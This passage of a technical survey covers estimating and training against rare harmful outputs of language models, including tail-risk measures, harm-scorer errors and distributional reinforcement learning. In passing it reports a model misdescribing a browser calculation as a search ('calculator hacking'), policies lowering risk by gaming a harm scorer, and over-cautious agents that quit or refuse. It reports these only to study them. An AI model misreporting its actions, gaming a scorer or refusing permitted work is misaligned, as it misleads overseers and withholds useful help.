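Setting $k = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model, $k = 0$ gives the model before fine-tuning, and positive values go further in the unsafe direction. The researchers choose a $k$ at which failures are common and label about 1,000 replies. For each failure, they calculate how quickly its log-probability changes with $k$. The average of these rates is the slope of the log failure rate, and they use it to extrapolate the log failure rate in a straight line back to $k = -1$.

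Tests of the method on Qwen3-8B used short coding tasks, such as comparing two secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates down to about one in 100,000. A scan that needs little compute and no labels sets $k$ beforehand.

Their comparison also showed a serious weakness of importance sampling: when failures could take several forms, the proposal sometimes produced the wrong ones. In one case, the true failure rate was 0.012%, and two importance-sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low. In another, a single failure with a large weight made an estimate 11 times too high. The straight-line method was closer in both cases, but elsewhere it was five times too high and, in its worst underestimate, about eight times too low. An auditor can't tell from the weighted samples alone whether harm is rare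 or the proposal fails to produce it.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid a separate proposal distribution by sampling only from the original model. They keep shifting effort toward partly written replies for which the model's internal representations suggest that harm is coming. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) had applied importance sampling to the inputs and also tried extrapolating from a model's activations.

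The best estimator depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found in small models that its own method often performed best when both errors counted equally. Methods that tended to overestimate performed best when underestimates counted more, as they probably should for severe harm.

### Hostile prompts with known frequencies

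If harm is concentrated in certain prompts, the developer can sample more of those prompts without changing the model. Suppose 1% of prompts are hostile, 2% of the replies to them have a loss of 10, and all other replies are harmless. A random sample of 10,000 prompts yields about two harmful replies, so the estimated risk has a relative error of about 70%. With 5,000 hostile prompts weighted by 0.02 and 5,000 ordinary prompts weighted by 1.98, the sample yields about 100 harmful replies and the error falls to 10%.

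The weights are correct only if 1% of traffic is hostile. If the true share is 3%, the CVaR at the 1% level is three times the estimate, and further sampling will not reveal the mistake.

The risk also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28%. The lower figure is too small to confirm by direct counting, and it could be an underestimate if the proposal missed some kinds of harm. But direct sampling did confirm that the riskiest rewordings produced harm sooner. A test with one wording per topic can therefore badly misjudge the risk, even if the developer knows how often the topic comes up.

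### Extrapolating from moderate to extreme cases

Jones and colleagues use a small test to predict how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment will be. For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ of a harmful output and calculate the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Under extreme value theory, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises among the riskiest prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

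Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the harm probability of the riskiest prompt. If $p$ is $10^{-6}$ for 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ for 1,000, that factor is two thirds. The forecast for $p$ is then about 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for 100,000.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions.

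The tests covered increases of up to three orders of magnitude and drew both sets of prompts from the same source. They don't show how well the method would work if attackers changed their approach after release.

Extrapolation needs moderate cases that resemble the extreme ones. Extrapolating from the size of past losses would fail for policy A, which has no losses between 0 and 1,000. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from differences in probability between prompts, so their method could still work if some prompts made the disaster somewhat more likely than others.

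### Measured rates and training levels

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct approach. OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the typical forecast of how often an undesired behavior would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside auditors can also use the method, though less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent traffic.

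Some errors were much larger. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report that they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking" for GPT-5.4, in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which a bigger sample would not fix.

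A report of zero failures also needs to include the sample size. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which a model showed no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 attempts. That result rules out only rates above about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

These measurements reach far further into the tail than any of the training experiments on language models:

| Work | Purpose | Smallest tail fraction or failure rate |
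|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Training | 20% |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Training | 10% |
| Liu and colleagues | Training | 10% |
| Angell and colleagues | Measurement | about 0.01% |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Measurement | about 0.001% |
| OpenAI | Measurement | 0.0005% |

The tail fraction $\alpha$ can be much larger than the failure rate. A failure that occurs in 0.001% of replies makes up one ten-thousandth of the worst 10%. Training at $\alpha = 10\%$ gives that failure at most ten times the weight that training on the average would, and only in the rare batches where it appears. At $\alpha = 0.001\%$, a batch would need 100,000 replies to contain, on average, one from the tail.

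Importance sampling could in principle reduce the number of samples needed by drawing training replies from a more harmful proposal distribution and weighting the updates. But the policy changes with every update, so the developer would have to keep recalculating the weights and checking that the proposal distribution still produced the policy's remaining failures.

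## What a harm score can say about severity

Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error in an estimated tail, but each sample's loss is still a score, usually assigned by another model. Tail measures select the outputs with the most extreme scores. Some of those outputs are severe, and others are in the tail because of a large scoring error.

### False alarms in the tail

Suppose one output in 100,000 is severe. A scorer gives a loss of 1,000 to every severe output and to one in every 1,000 harmless outputs, and zero to everything else. In a million outputs, 10 severe ones and about 1,000 harmless ones get the high loss, so about 99% of the outputs with that loss are harmless.

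CVaR over the worst 0.1% covers 1,000 outputs, all of them flagged, so it equals 1,000. If training removed every severe output, false alarms would still fill the worst 0.1% and CVaR would stay at 1,000. If training removed every false alarm instead, CVaR would drop to 10 without preventing any harm. A model could lower CVaR this way by avoiding whatever sets off the scorer, such as the names of drugs. The scorer could flag only about one harmless output in 100,000 for even half of the flagged outputs to be severe.

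People could check the thousand or so flagged outputs once, before release. Checking them after every training update would be far more expensive.

### Offsets that differ between prompts

Most learned scores come from comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of such choices, predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ leaves them unchanged. The zero level is therefore arbitrary for each prompt separately, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and no amount of comparison data can determine it.

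The offsets don't affect ordinary fine-tuning, because they add the same amount to every policy's average. But they can change which replies fall in a tail pooled across prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are about cooking and half are about chemistry, and 1% of the replies to each kind score 10 while the rest score zero. The worst 1% of all replies then contains the bad replies of both kinds. If we add 20 to every cooking score, the scores fit the labelers' choices equally well, but even a harmless cooking reply now scores higher than the worst chemistry reply. The pooled tail then contains only cooking replies, so training no longer discourages bad chemistry replies.

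A per-prompt CVaR avoids the problem, because adding $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt keeps its replies in the same order and shifts its CVaR by $c(x)$ whatever the policy does. Arbitrary offsets therefore don't affect the per-prompt method of Liu and colleagues. Chittepu and colleagues pool costs over all prompts, so they need a cost model whose scores are comparable across prompts.

Scores from trained reward models often aren't comparable across prompts. *InfAlign* scored 100 replies to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between a reply's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt. *WildReward* (2026) tested whether good replies outscore bad ones across different prompts. Its own model was more consistent, which the paper attributes to training on ratings from one global scale instead of on pairs of replies.

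### A zero point without a unit of harm

Safe RLHF fixes the offset for each prompt by using labels that mark replies as safe or harmful. Besides the comparison term, the cost model's training loss includes $-\log\sigma(C)$ for each reply labeled harmful and $-\log\sigma(-C)$ for each reply labeled safe, where $C$ is the reply's cost and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. With these terms, adding a constant to the cost of every reply to a prompt changes the loss. On their own, they would make $C$ the log odds that a worker labels the reply harmful, so a cost of zero would mean an even chance of that label on every prompt.

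However, log odds measure how clearly a reply is harmful, not how much harm it does. If 99.9% of workers would call a crude insult harmful, its score is about 6.9. A reply that recommends a dangerous drug dose could kill someone, but if only 90% of workers would notice the danger, it scores about 2.2. A pooled tail would rank the insult as worse, and the comparisons can't correct this because each one is between replies to the same prompt.

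In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer the strength of preferences from indirect signs, such as how quickly a labeler chose. Because some labelers are faster than others, the method ranks comparisons by speed only within groups, such as comparisons made by the same labeler. On synthetic data, it matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61–83% of the data. Speed probably couldn't distinguish among extreme harms, since a labeler may reject a reply that endangers one person as quickly as one that endangers a thousand. Asking people to rate severity directly seems more promising, but the raters would have to agree on how far apart the levels of the scale are, as well as on their order.

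### Stretching the scale

To see why the spacing matters, suppose two developers rank all harms in the same order, but one uses the squares of the other's scores. Policy D has a loss of 10 with probability 0.5%, and policy E has a loss of 6 with probability 1.5%. Otherwise, neither has any loss.

| Measure | D, original | E, original | D, squared | E, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk, $\alpha = 1\%$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
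| CVaR, $\alpha = 1\%$ | 5 | 6 | 50 | 36 |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 0.01$ | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

D ranks better than E under CVaR and entropic risk on the original scale, but worse on the squared scale. D ranks better on both scales under value-at-risk. For any continuous increasing function $f$, the quantile of $f(X)$ is $f$ applied to the quantile of $X$, so applying $f$ to the harm scores never reverses a ranking by value-at-risk.

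Under CVaR, D is safer only if the worse harm is less than twice as bad as the milder one. How many times worse it is is a moral judgment, and a score that only ranks harms doesn't include that information. Value-at-risk doesn't require this judgment, but only because it doesn't depend on how bad the losses beyond the quantile are.

A developer who trusts only the order of the harm scores could set several severity levels and cap the probability of exceeding each one, with the strictest cap on the worst harms. These caps would still hold under any change to the scale that preserved the order, provided the developer converted the levels in the same way.

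### Heavy-tailed errors

So far the scorer's mistakes have all been the same size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied KL-penalized training when some errors are enormous. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. They proved that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

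For example, suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to 1% adds about 20 to the average and produces a KL divergence of about 0.08. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds the same amount but produces a divergence of only 0.00015. If these high rewards are scoring errors, the replies are no better than before. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty improves true quality, and the improvement has no limit if quality is unbounded.

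Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024 and found that both looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13. But they warn that real reward errors probably depend on quality, in which case light tails don't guarantee a good outcome.

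In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which left the ranking of replies unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose at first and then collapsed. The score was much steadier under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making a reply many times as likely as before. Both penalties used the same coefficient, and the Rényi divergences tested are never smaller than KL, so a stronger overall penalty may explain part of the improvement.

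If some harmful replies get hugely negative harm scores, minimizing the average score is open to the failure Kwa and colleagues describe. Minimizing CVaR isn't, because lowering a score that is already far below its threshold doesn't reduce CVaR. But large positive errors on harmless replies inflate both CVaR and entropic risk. If those errors are heavy-tailed, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$ is infinite for every positive $\theta$. Real scores are bounded, so in practice the largest error would determine the entropic risk. CVaR remains finite as long as the average does, though errors may make up most of it.

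### How much an extreme score reveals

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what an extreme score implies when it is the sum of a bounded true value and an independent error. Their subject is high rewards, but the mathematics applies equally to harm:

- With normally distributed errors, the outputs with the most extreme scores have the highest true values.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, the average true value levels off below the maximum.
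- With heavier tails, it returns to the average over all outputs, so an extreme score reveals nothing.

In the middle case, suppose one output in 100,000 has a true loss of 10, the rest have a loss of zero, and the score's errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1. For any score above 10, the odds that an output is severe are $e^{10}/99{,}999$, or about 0.22, so at most 18% of the highest-scoring outputs are severe.

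Normally distributed errors can also mislead if their spread differs between kinds of output. The most extreme scores then come from the kinds that the scorer rates least consistently. If a harm scorer is least consistent on harmless fiction about crime, the outputs it scores highest could be mostly such fiction.

Gui and colleagues tested real reward models by comparing their scores with verified correctness across 65 pairings of a task and a reward model. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than average in only six pairings, all on the same programming task. This is mildly encouraging, but each prompt had only 32 answers, so the test couldn't reveal errors confined to the top thousandth of scores.

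The training objective determines which end of the scale needs to be accurate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that under ordinary KL-penalized training, errors among the best replies do the most damage, because the optimal policy weights replies by the exponential of their reward. In their calculations, ranking just the best 10% correctly was nearly enough at moderate KL divergence. With a tail measure of harm, errors among the worst replies should matter most instead.

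Their remedy may also work for harm. They had a language model refine a grading rubric by comparing pairs of replies. Models trained with a rubric refined on one pair of excellent replies won 36.8% of comparisons with a stronger model, compared with 33.5% when the pair was only good. For harm, one would refine the rubric on pairs of very bad replies so that it distinguishes severe replies from unpleasant ones.

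### Conformal tail risk control

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and calibrate a cut-off for its machine-assigned harm scores against human ratings. Their method covers any weighted average of loss quantiles, including the average, CVaR and value-at-risk, but not entropic risk. It works as follows:

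1. For a sample of prompts, generate several replies to each and collect a machine score and a human rating for every reply.
2. For each possible cut-off, keep the replies that score below it and record the worst human rating among them. If none are left, the model refuses, which counts as zero harm.
3. Calculate the risk of these worst ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cut-off for which the result is within the target, both there and at every lower cut-off.

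When deployed, the system draws replies until one scores below the cut-off. The risk measured by human ratings is then within the target for new prompts from the same distribution, with a chosen confidence such as 95%. This holds no matter how poorly the machine scores match the human ratings, although the system has to draw more replies when they match poorly. False alarms do less damage here than in training because each one only requires another draw.

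The main guarantee holds exactly only as the number of prompts approaches infinity. Two versions that are more cautious hold for any sample size, but they give loose bounds for small tails. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the simpler one assigns the maximum possible harm to the worst 1.8% of outcomes, so its bound on CVaR at the 1% level is always that maximum.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 prompts, using 60% of them for calibration. At tail fractions of 50%, 25% and 10%, all three versions kept CVaR on the remaining prompts within the target, and the main version needed the fewest draws. However, the "human" ratings came from the toxicity classifier Detoxify instead of people, and the machine scores came from versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data. The experiment therefore supports the statistical method but didn't test whether human ratings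 capture severity.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

A developer can also hedge against scoring errors by combining several scorers into an ensemble. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* describes ensembles as a practical way to account for uncertainty in reward modeling. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward model errors, but Eisenstein and colleagues reported later that year that they did not eliminate it, because the scorers in an ensemble often made the same mistakes.

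For harm, the pessimistic choice is to use the highest score in the ensemble. This catches more severe outputs but also produces many more false alarms. With five independent scorers like the one in the first example, at least one would flag about 5,000 harmless outputs in a million, and only 0.2% of all flagged outputs would be severe. Requiring two scorers to agree would leave about one false alarm per million, so ten of every eleven flagged outputs would be severe. But if the second scorer repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about 500 false alarms would remain, and only 2% of flagged outputs would be severe. Requiring agreement also misses more severe outputs, since two independent scorers that each catch 90% of them would both catch only 81%. The highest score therefore seems better suited to a filter, and agreement to a training objective.

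Another form of pessimism is to search less hard for extreme scores. Gui and colleagues normally picked the highest-scoring of 32 answers, but tested picking from fewer wherever labeled data showed that the top scores were unreliable. This raised correctness by about 9 percentage points in the six combinations with unreliable top scores, and by under one point over all 65. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead bases the degree of pessimism on the shape of the scores' tail, which requires no labels. In Gui and colleagues' data, a simpler label-free measure, the spread of the top scores, was worse than chance at predicting where limiting the number of answers would help.

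## What distributional reinforcement learning has shown

A harm scorer rates finished outputs, but an agent that acts in many steps also has to judge, partway through, how bad the outcome could be. In most reinforcement learning, the critic predicts only the average return from that point on. *Distributional* reinforcement learning trains the critic to predict the whole probability distribution of returns, which is enough to calculate any law-invariant risk measure. Researchers used this method to compare risk measures on games and robots several years before anyone tried risk-averse fine-tuning on language models.

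### Learning a distribution of future losses

Let $Z(s,a)$ be the random loss still to come when an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. The *distributional Bellman equation* is

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} C + \gamma\, Z(S',A'),$$

where $C$ is the loss at this step, $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action, and the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ gives later losses less weight. The symbol $\overset{D}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. Taking the average of each side gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

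In the earlier dialogue, one user in ten turns hostile, and helping a hostile user has a 10% chance of a loss of 10. Once the critic has learned this distribution for the hostile state, the equation gives the distribution at the start, a 1% chance of a loss of 10. An ordinary critic would learn only the average losses, 1 in the hostile state and 0.1 at the start.

The critic usually represents the distribution by its quantiles and learns them by *quantile regression*. For a predicted $u$-quantile $q$ and a target $z$, the loss function is

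$$\ell_u(z,q) = u\,(z-q)_+ + (1-u)\,(q-z)_+.$$

This is the score for value-at-risk given earlier, with $u = 1 - \alpha$, except for its scale and a term that doesn't involve $q$. The target $z$ is the loss at this step plus a discounted quantile that the critic predicts for the next step, so the critic learns partly from its own predictions.

An early method, QR-DQN, predicts a fixed set of quantiles. With 100 of them, the levels are 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%. Policy A has no loss in 99.9% of conversations, so all 100 quantiles are zero. The critic would estimate both the average loss and the 1% CVaR as zero, when the correct values are 1 and 100. It would need more than 500 quantiles for any of them to be nonzero. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) bounds this kind of error. Over $H$ steps, with $N$ quantiles and total losses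 that span a range $\Delta$, the error in CVaR is at most $H\Delta/(2\alpha N)$. For policy A the bound is 500, so the theory permits an even larger error than the 100 here.

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) replaced the fixed set of quantiles with a network that takes the level $u$ as input and returns the matching quantile. Training draws $u$ at random between 0 and 1. The network can then represent any part of the tail, but only one draw in a thousand falls in the worst 0.1%, and the training data must still contain the disasters. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions later networks that force the quantiles to stay in order. Without this constraint, a network can predict a 99% quantile that is lower than its 95% quantile.

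### Reading a risk measure off the critic

To calculate a spectral measure, one draws quantile levels from a distorted distribution and averages the critic's predictions at those levels. If $U$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the levels are:

| Measure | Quantile level to sample |
|---|---|
| Average | $U$ |
| CVaR | $1 - \alpha + \alpha U$ |
| Power | $U^{1/(1+\lambda)}$ |
| Wang | $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(U) + \lambda)$ |

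For entropic risk, ordinary draws are enough.

Dabney and colleagues used 32 draws per decision. For policy A and the Wang measure with $\lambda = 1$, 32 draws would include the disaster only about 45% of the time, even with a perfect critic. More draws would fix this with little extra computation, because they require only further passes through part of the network and no new episodes.

An agent can switch to choosing actions by CVaR without retraining the critic, but the critic's predictions describe the policy it learned from. The switch changes the policy, so the old predictions may no longer hold. In their experiments, Dabney and colleagues also used the risk measure's distortion to select the next action $A'$ in the training targets, so each risk measure had its own critic.

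### Atari games and robot grasping

Learning the distribution of returns improved scores even without risk aversion. On 57 Atari games, an implicit quantile network that chose actions by their average return had a median score of 218% of human level. QR-DQN, which also learns the distribution, reached 193%, and DQN, a standard agent that learns only the average, reached 79%.

Dabney and colleagues tried the distortions on six of the games. Risk-averse agents did much better than the risk-neutral one on two of them, Asterix and Assault. But CVaR at the 10% level did worse than the risk-neutral agent on Q*bert and Space Invaders, and a risk-seeking Wang distortion did clearly worse on three of the six games. All of these scores are averages over episodes, so they show that risk aversion sometimes improved the average, which is not its purpose, but they don't measure performance in the worst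 episodes. One explanation the researchers offer is that risk aversion encourages an agent to stay alive longer, which in many games also earns more points.

*Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (Bodnar, Li and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to robot arms that use a camera to pick objects out of a bin. A successful grasp earned 1 point and a failed one 0, with a penalty of 0.01 per time step. In simulation, the agents learned by practicing. The agents for the real robots learned only from 559,642 recorded episodes, and seven robots then made 210 grasp attempts with each policy.

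| Method | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| QT-Opt (ordinary critic) | 90.3% | 70.0% |
| Implicit quantiles, average | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 40\%$ | 93.8% | 85.2% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 25\%$ | 93.3% | not tested |
| Power, $\lambda = 2$ | 95.0% | 83.8% |
| Wang, $\lambda = 0.75$ | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Wang, risk-seeking | 89.8% | 78.1% |

Every risk-averse policy beat the risk-neutral ones, but power weights did best in simulation and Wang weights did best on the real robots. With 210 attempts per policy, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is about 3.5 percentage points, so the order of the risk-averse policies on the real robots could easily be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the 12-point gain from replacing the ordinary critic.

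Robots running risk-averse policies adjusted their grip or moved objects to easier positions, and the CVaR policy sometimes dropped a badly held object on purpose to try again. The risk-seeking policy often hit the bin hard. Gripper fingers broke once in total under the three risk-averse policies, eight times under the three risk-neutral ones and four times under the risk-seeking one. The reward contained no penalty for damage, so the gentler handling was a side effect. Bodnar and colleagues caution that the numbers are too small to be statistically significant.

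Too much risk aversion caused other failures. In simulation, the agent trained on CVaR at the 25% level tended to end the episode immediately, which carried no penalty, and its success rate fluctuated during training. In the real-world tests, robots running risk-averse policies often hovered over a difficult paper cup sleeve without ever trying to grasp it. Both behaviors resemble a language model refusing whenever an answer carries some risk.

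In further simulations, agents that learned from data recorded from a scripted policy with a 46% success rate did better than agents that learned from the full history of a training run. When the data came from a nearly optimal policy, with an 89% success rate, no method learned to grasp reasonably well. The researchers conclude that recorded data must be diverse. A developer who trains a critic on the logs of a mostly harmless model may have the same problem, since the logs would contain few examples of what to avoid.

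### Why the best CVaR at each step can be the wrong choice

The agents in these experiments chose the action with the lowest predicted risk for the rest of the episode. Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that, when risk is measured by CVaR, this rule is not guaranteed to minimize either static or nested CVaR. Two small examples adapted from theirs, both with $\alpha = 10\%$, show why.

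Suppose an agent can accept a certain loss of 9 or take a gamble. The gamble has a 20% chance of leading to a second stage, which has a 20% chance of a loss of 10. The critic keeps the full distribution, in which the chance of losing 10 is 4%. The gamble's CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is therefore 4, and the agent gambles. Nested CVaR replaces the second stage with its own CVaR, which is 10. The gamble then has a 20% chance of a loss of 10, so its nested CVaR is also 10 and the certain loss is better.

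Now suppose an unavoidable first step has a 20% chance of a loss of 10. The agent then chooses between a certain loss of 9 and a 20% chance of a loss of 10. Looking only at what is still to come, the CVaR is 9 for the certain loss and 10 for the gamble, so the agent accepts the certain loss. Its total is 19 in a fifth of episodes, which gives a static CVaR of 19. If it always gambled, it would lose 20 in 4% of episodes and 10 in another 32%, and the static CVaR would be only

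$$\frac{0.04 \times 20 + 0.06 \times 10}{0.1} = 14.$$

Unlike nested CVaR, the rule passes back whole distributions instead of risk values, and unlike static CVaR, it ignores the loss accumulated so far.

Lim and Malik correct the rule for static CVaR by carrying a threshold through the episode:

1. At the start, choose the action with the lowest predicted CVaR, and set $v$ to the value-at-risk of its predicted loss.
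2. After each step, subtract the loss just incurred from $v$, and divide by $\gamma$ if later losses are discounted.
3. Choose the next action to minimize $\mathbb{E}[(Z(s,a)-v)_+]$, calculated from the critic's quantiles.

Training uses the same rule to pick $A'$. If the critic has learned the distribution for always gambling in the example, $v$ starts at 10 and drops to 0 after a first loss of 10. The average excess is then 2 for the gamble and 9 for the certain loss, so the agent correctly gambles.

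The idea is close to pre-commitment with a running total, but learning is faster because the critic does not take the threshold as an input. In exchange, the guarantee is weaker. Lim and Malik assume that the best policy is unique and depends only on the current state. Under some further conditions, they prove that the corrected update leaves that policy's predictions unchanged once the critic has learned them, but they do not prove that training will reach those predictions. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) makes the same criticism and adds that the threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in that distribution affect the choice of actions.

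In one test, an agent makes three choices between a variable reward, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a steadier one, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 70\%$, always taking the variable reward gives the better CVaR for the total, 1.93 against 1.86 (higher is better). For the last choice alone, however, the steadier reward looks better, 0.60 against 0.50, so the uncorrected rule is too cautious. The corrected agent did better at every $\alpha$ tested. It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, on both simulated prices and real prices from 2016 to 2019, with the largest advantage at small $\alpha$.

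On Asterix, after 30 million training steps at the 25% level, Lim and Malik found that the uncorrected rule gave a worse average and a worse CVaR than risk-neutral training, while the corrected rule generally gave the best CVaR. Dabney and colleagues had found a large benefit from risk aversion on the same game. The two experiments differed in training length and in how they scored an episode, and Lim and Malik used only three training runs, so the disagreement is probably better evidence of how fragile such comparisons are than of anything about Asterix.

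### What dynamic programming can optimize exactly

*Dynamic programming* finds a policy by working backward and choosing the best action in each state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade proved that, for a fixed number of steps without discounting, the only continuous measures for which this always gives the best policy are the average and entropic risk, up to rescalings that preserve the ranking. This is true even with perfect knowledge of every distribution.

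The proof uses two conditions. First, the choice in one state must not depend on what might have happened in other states, so mixing two losses with the same third loss must not reverse their order. This condition extends fair-coin independence to coins with any bias, and leaves only measures that rank losses by the average of some function of the loss. Second, the choice must not depend on the loss so far, so adding a constant to both losses must not reverse their order. Among the remaining measures, only the average and entropic risk satisfy the second condition.

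A distributional critic can evaluate many more risk measures than an ordinary critic, but it does not expand the set that can be optimized exactly step by step. With discounting, even entropic risk cannot be optimized exactly this way unless $\theta$ changes from step to step.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) prove that distributional dynamic programming can bring CVaR as close to its best value as desired if the state includes the running total of rewards and one searches over starting thresholds. Their agent takes the running total as an input, so changing the starting total changes its goal without retraining. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores. A single agent could in principle also serve several CVaR thresholds.

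*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) extends the approach to spectral measures, expressed as weighted averages of CVaRs that each have their own threshold. The algorithm takes the thresholds from the critic's predictions at the start of an episode, trains a policy with those thresholds fixed, and repeats. No round makes the measure worse, but the process may not reach the best policy.

They tested it on a simulated lunar lander in gusty wind. The table gives returns, where higher is better, with standard deviations over five training runs.

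| Trained on | Average return | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average, ordinary state | 32.7 ± 9.0 | −24.8 ± 23.4 |
| Average, running total in the state | 27.4 ± 12.9 | −8.1 ± 17.4 |
| CVaR at 20%, step by step | 18.5 ± 22.1 | −18.8 ± 31.7 |
| CVaR at 20%, whole episode | 22.3 ± 12.7 | −13.5 ± 14.5 |
| Half average, half CVaR at 20% | 31.7 ± 11.2 | −2.9 ± 20.6 |

The agent trained on CVaR alone had a worse tail than an agent of the same design trained on the average. Moghimi and Ku attribute this mainly to blindness to success, the problem Greenberg and colleagues had described. Giving half the weight to the average produced the best tail, with little loss in average return. However, the results varied so much between runs that none of these tail differences is reliable.

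In a trading simulation with much less variation between runs, however, the step-by-step rule did slightly better at the 20% level, with a CVaR of −0.17 against −0.21 for the whole-episode method, although its average return was lower (0.40 against 0.56). At the 50% level it did worse, with a CVaR of 0.14 against 0.27.

### Moving these methods to language models

Agents in games and robotics face randomness they cannot control, but a language model faces none within a single reply. In the setup of Chaudhary and colleagues, the reward is also zero until the reply ends. The distributional Bellman equation then reduces to the statement that the distribution of the final loss for a half-written reply is a mixture of the distributions after each possible next token. A critic that learned these distributions could flag a half-written reply whose chance of ending badly had started to rise. But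 it would measure only the risk from the model's own sampling, unless it also covered the user's later messages.

Because the whole loss arrives at the end of the reply, Lim and Malik's threshold stays the same throughout, and the critic can use the final loss as the target for every partial reply instead of learning from its own predictions. This avoids one source of error, but the 1,000 training examples from a 1,000-token reply all have the same loss, so they provide little more information than one example about how often disasters happen. A critic can apply what it learns from one prompt to similar ones, but it has no basis for predicting a kind of harm that never appears in its data.

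The KL penalty complicates this slightly. Implementations usually apply it to each token, as Chaudhary and colleagues do, so part of the reward arrives before the reply ends. If a critic predicted harm and penalty together, harmless but unusual replies would fall in its tail, which is the same problem Liu and colleagues' risk measure has. The developer would therefore have to train a separate critic for the harm score.

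A reply's loss can also be uncertain because people disagree about how harmful it is. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) learn a distribution of rewards for each action from recorded expert behavior, and usually train the policy on CVaR at the 5% level. They worked with animal behavior and simulated robots. For a chatbot, a similar method could give a fixed reply a spread of possible harm scores, so the reply would carry some risk even if the model always produced it. The developer would have to decide whether to treat a disputed harm the same as a rare one.

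The largest practical obstacle is that GRPO has no critic for a quantile network to replace. It uses the other replies in each group instead, and a group is too small to estimate where a rare tail begins. A quantile network trained on many prompts could supply that threshold. Liu and colleagues' threshold network is close to an implicit quantile network for complete replies, but they trained it only at tail fractions of 10% and above, so its usefulness for much rarer harms is untested.
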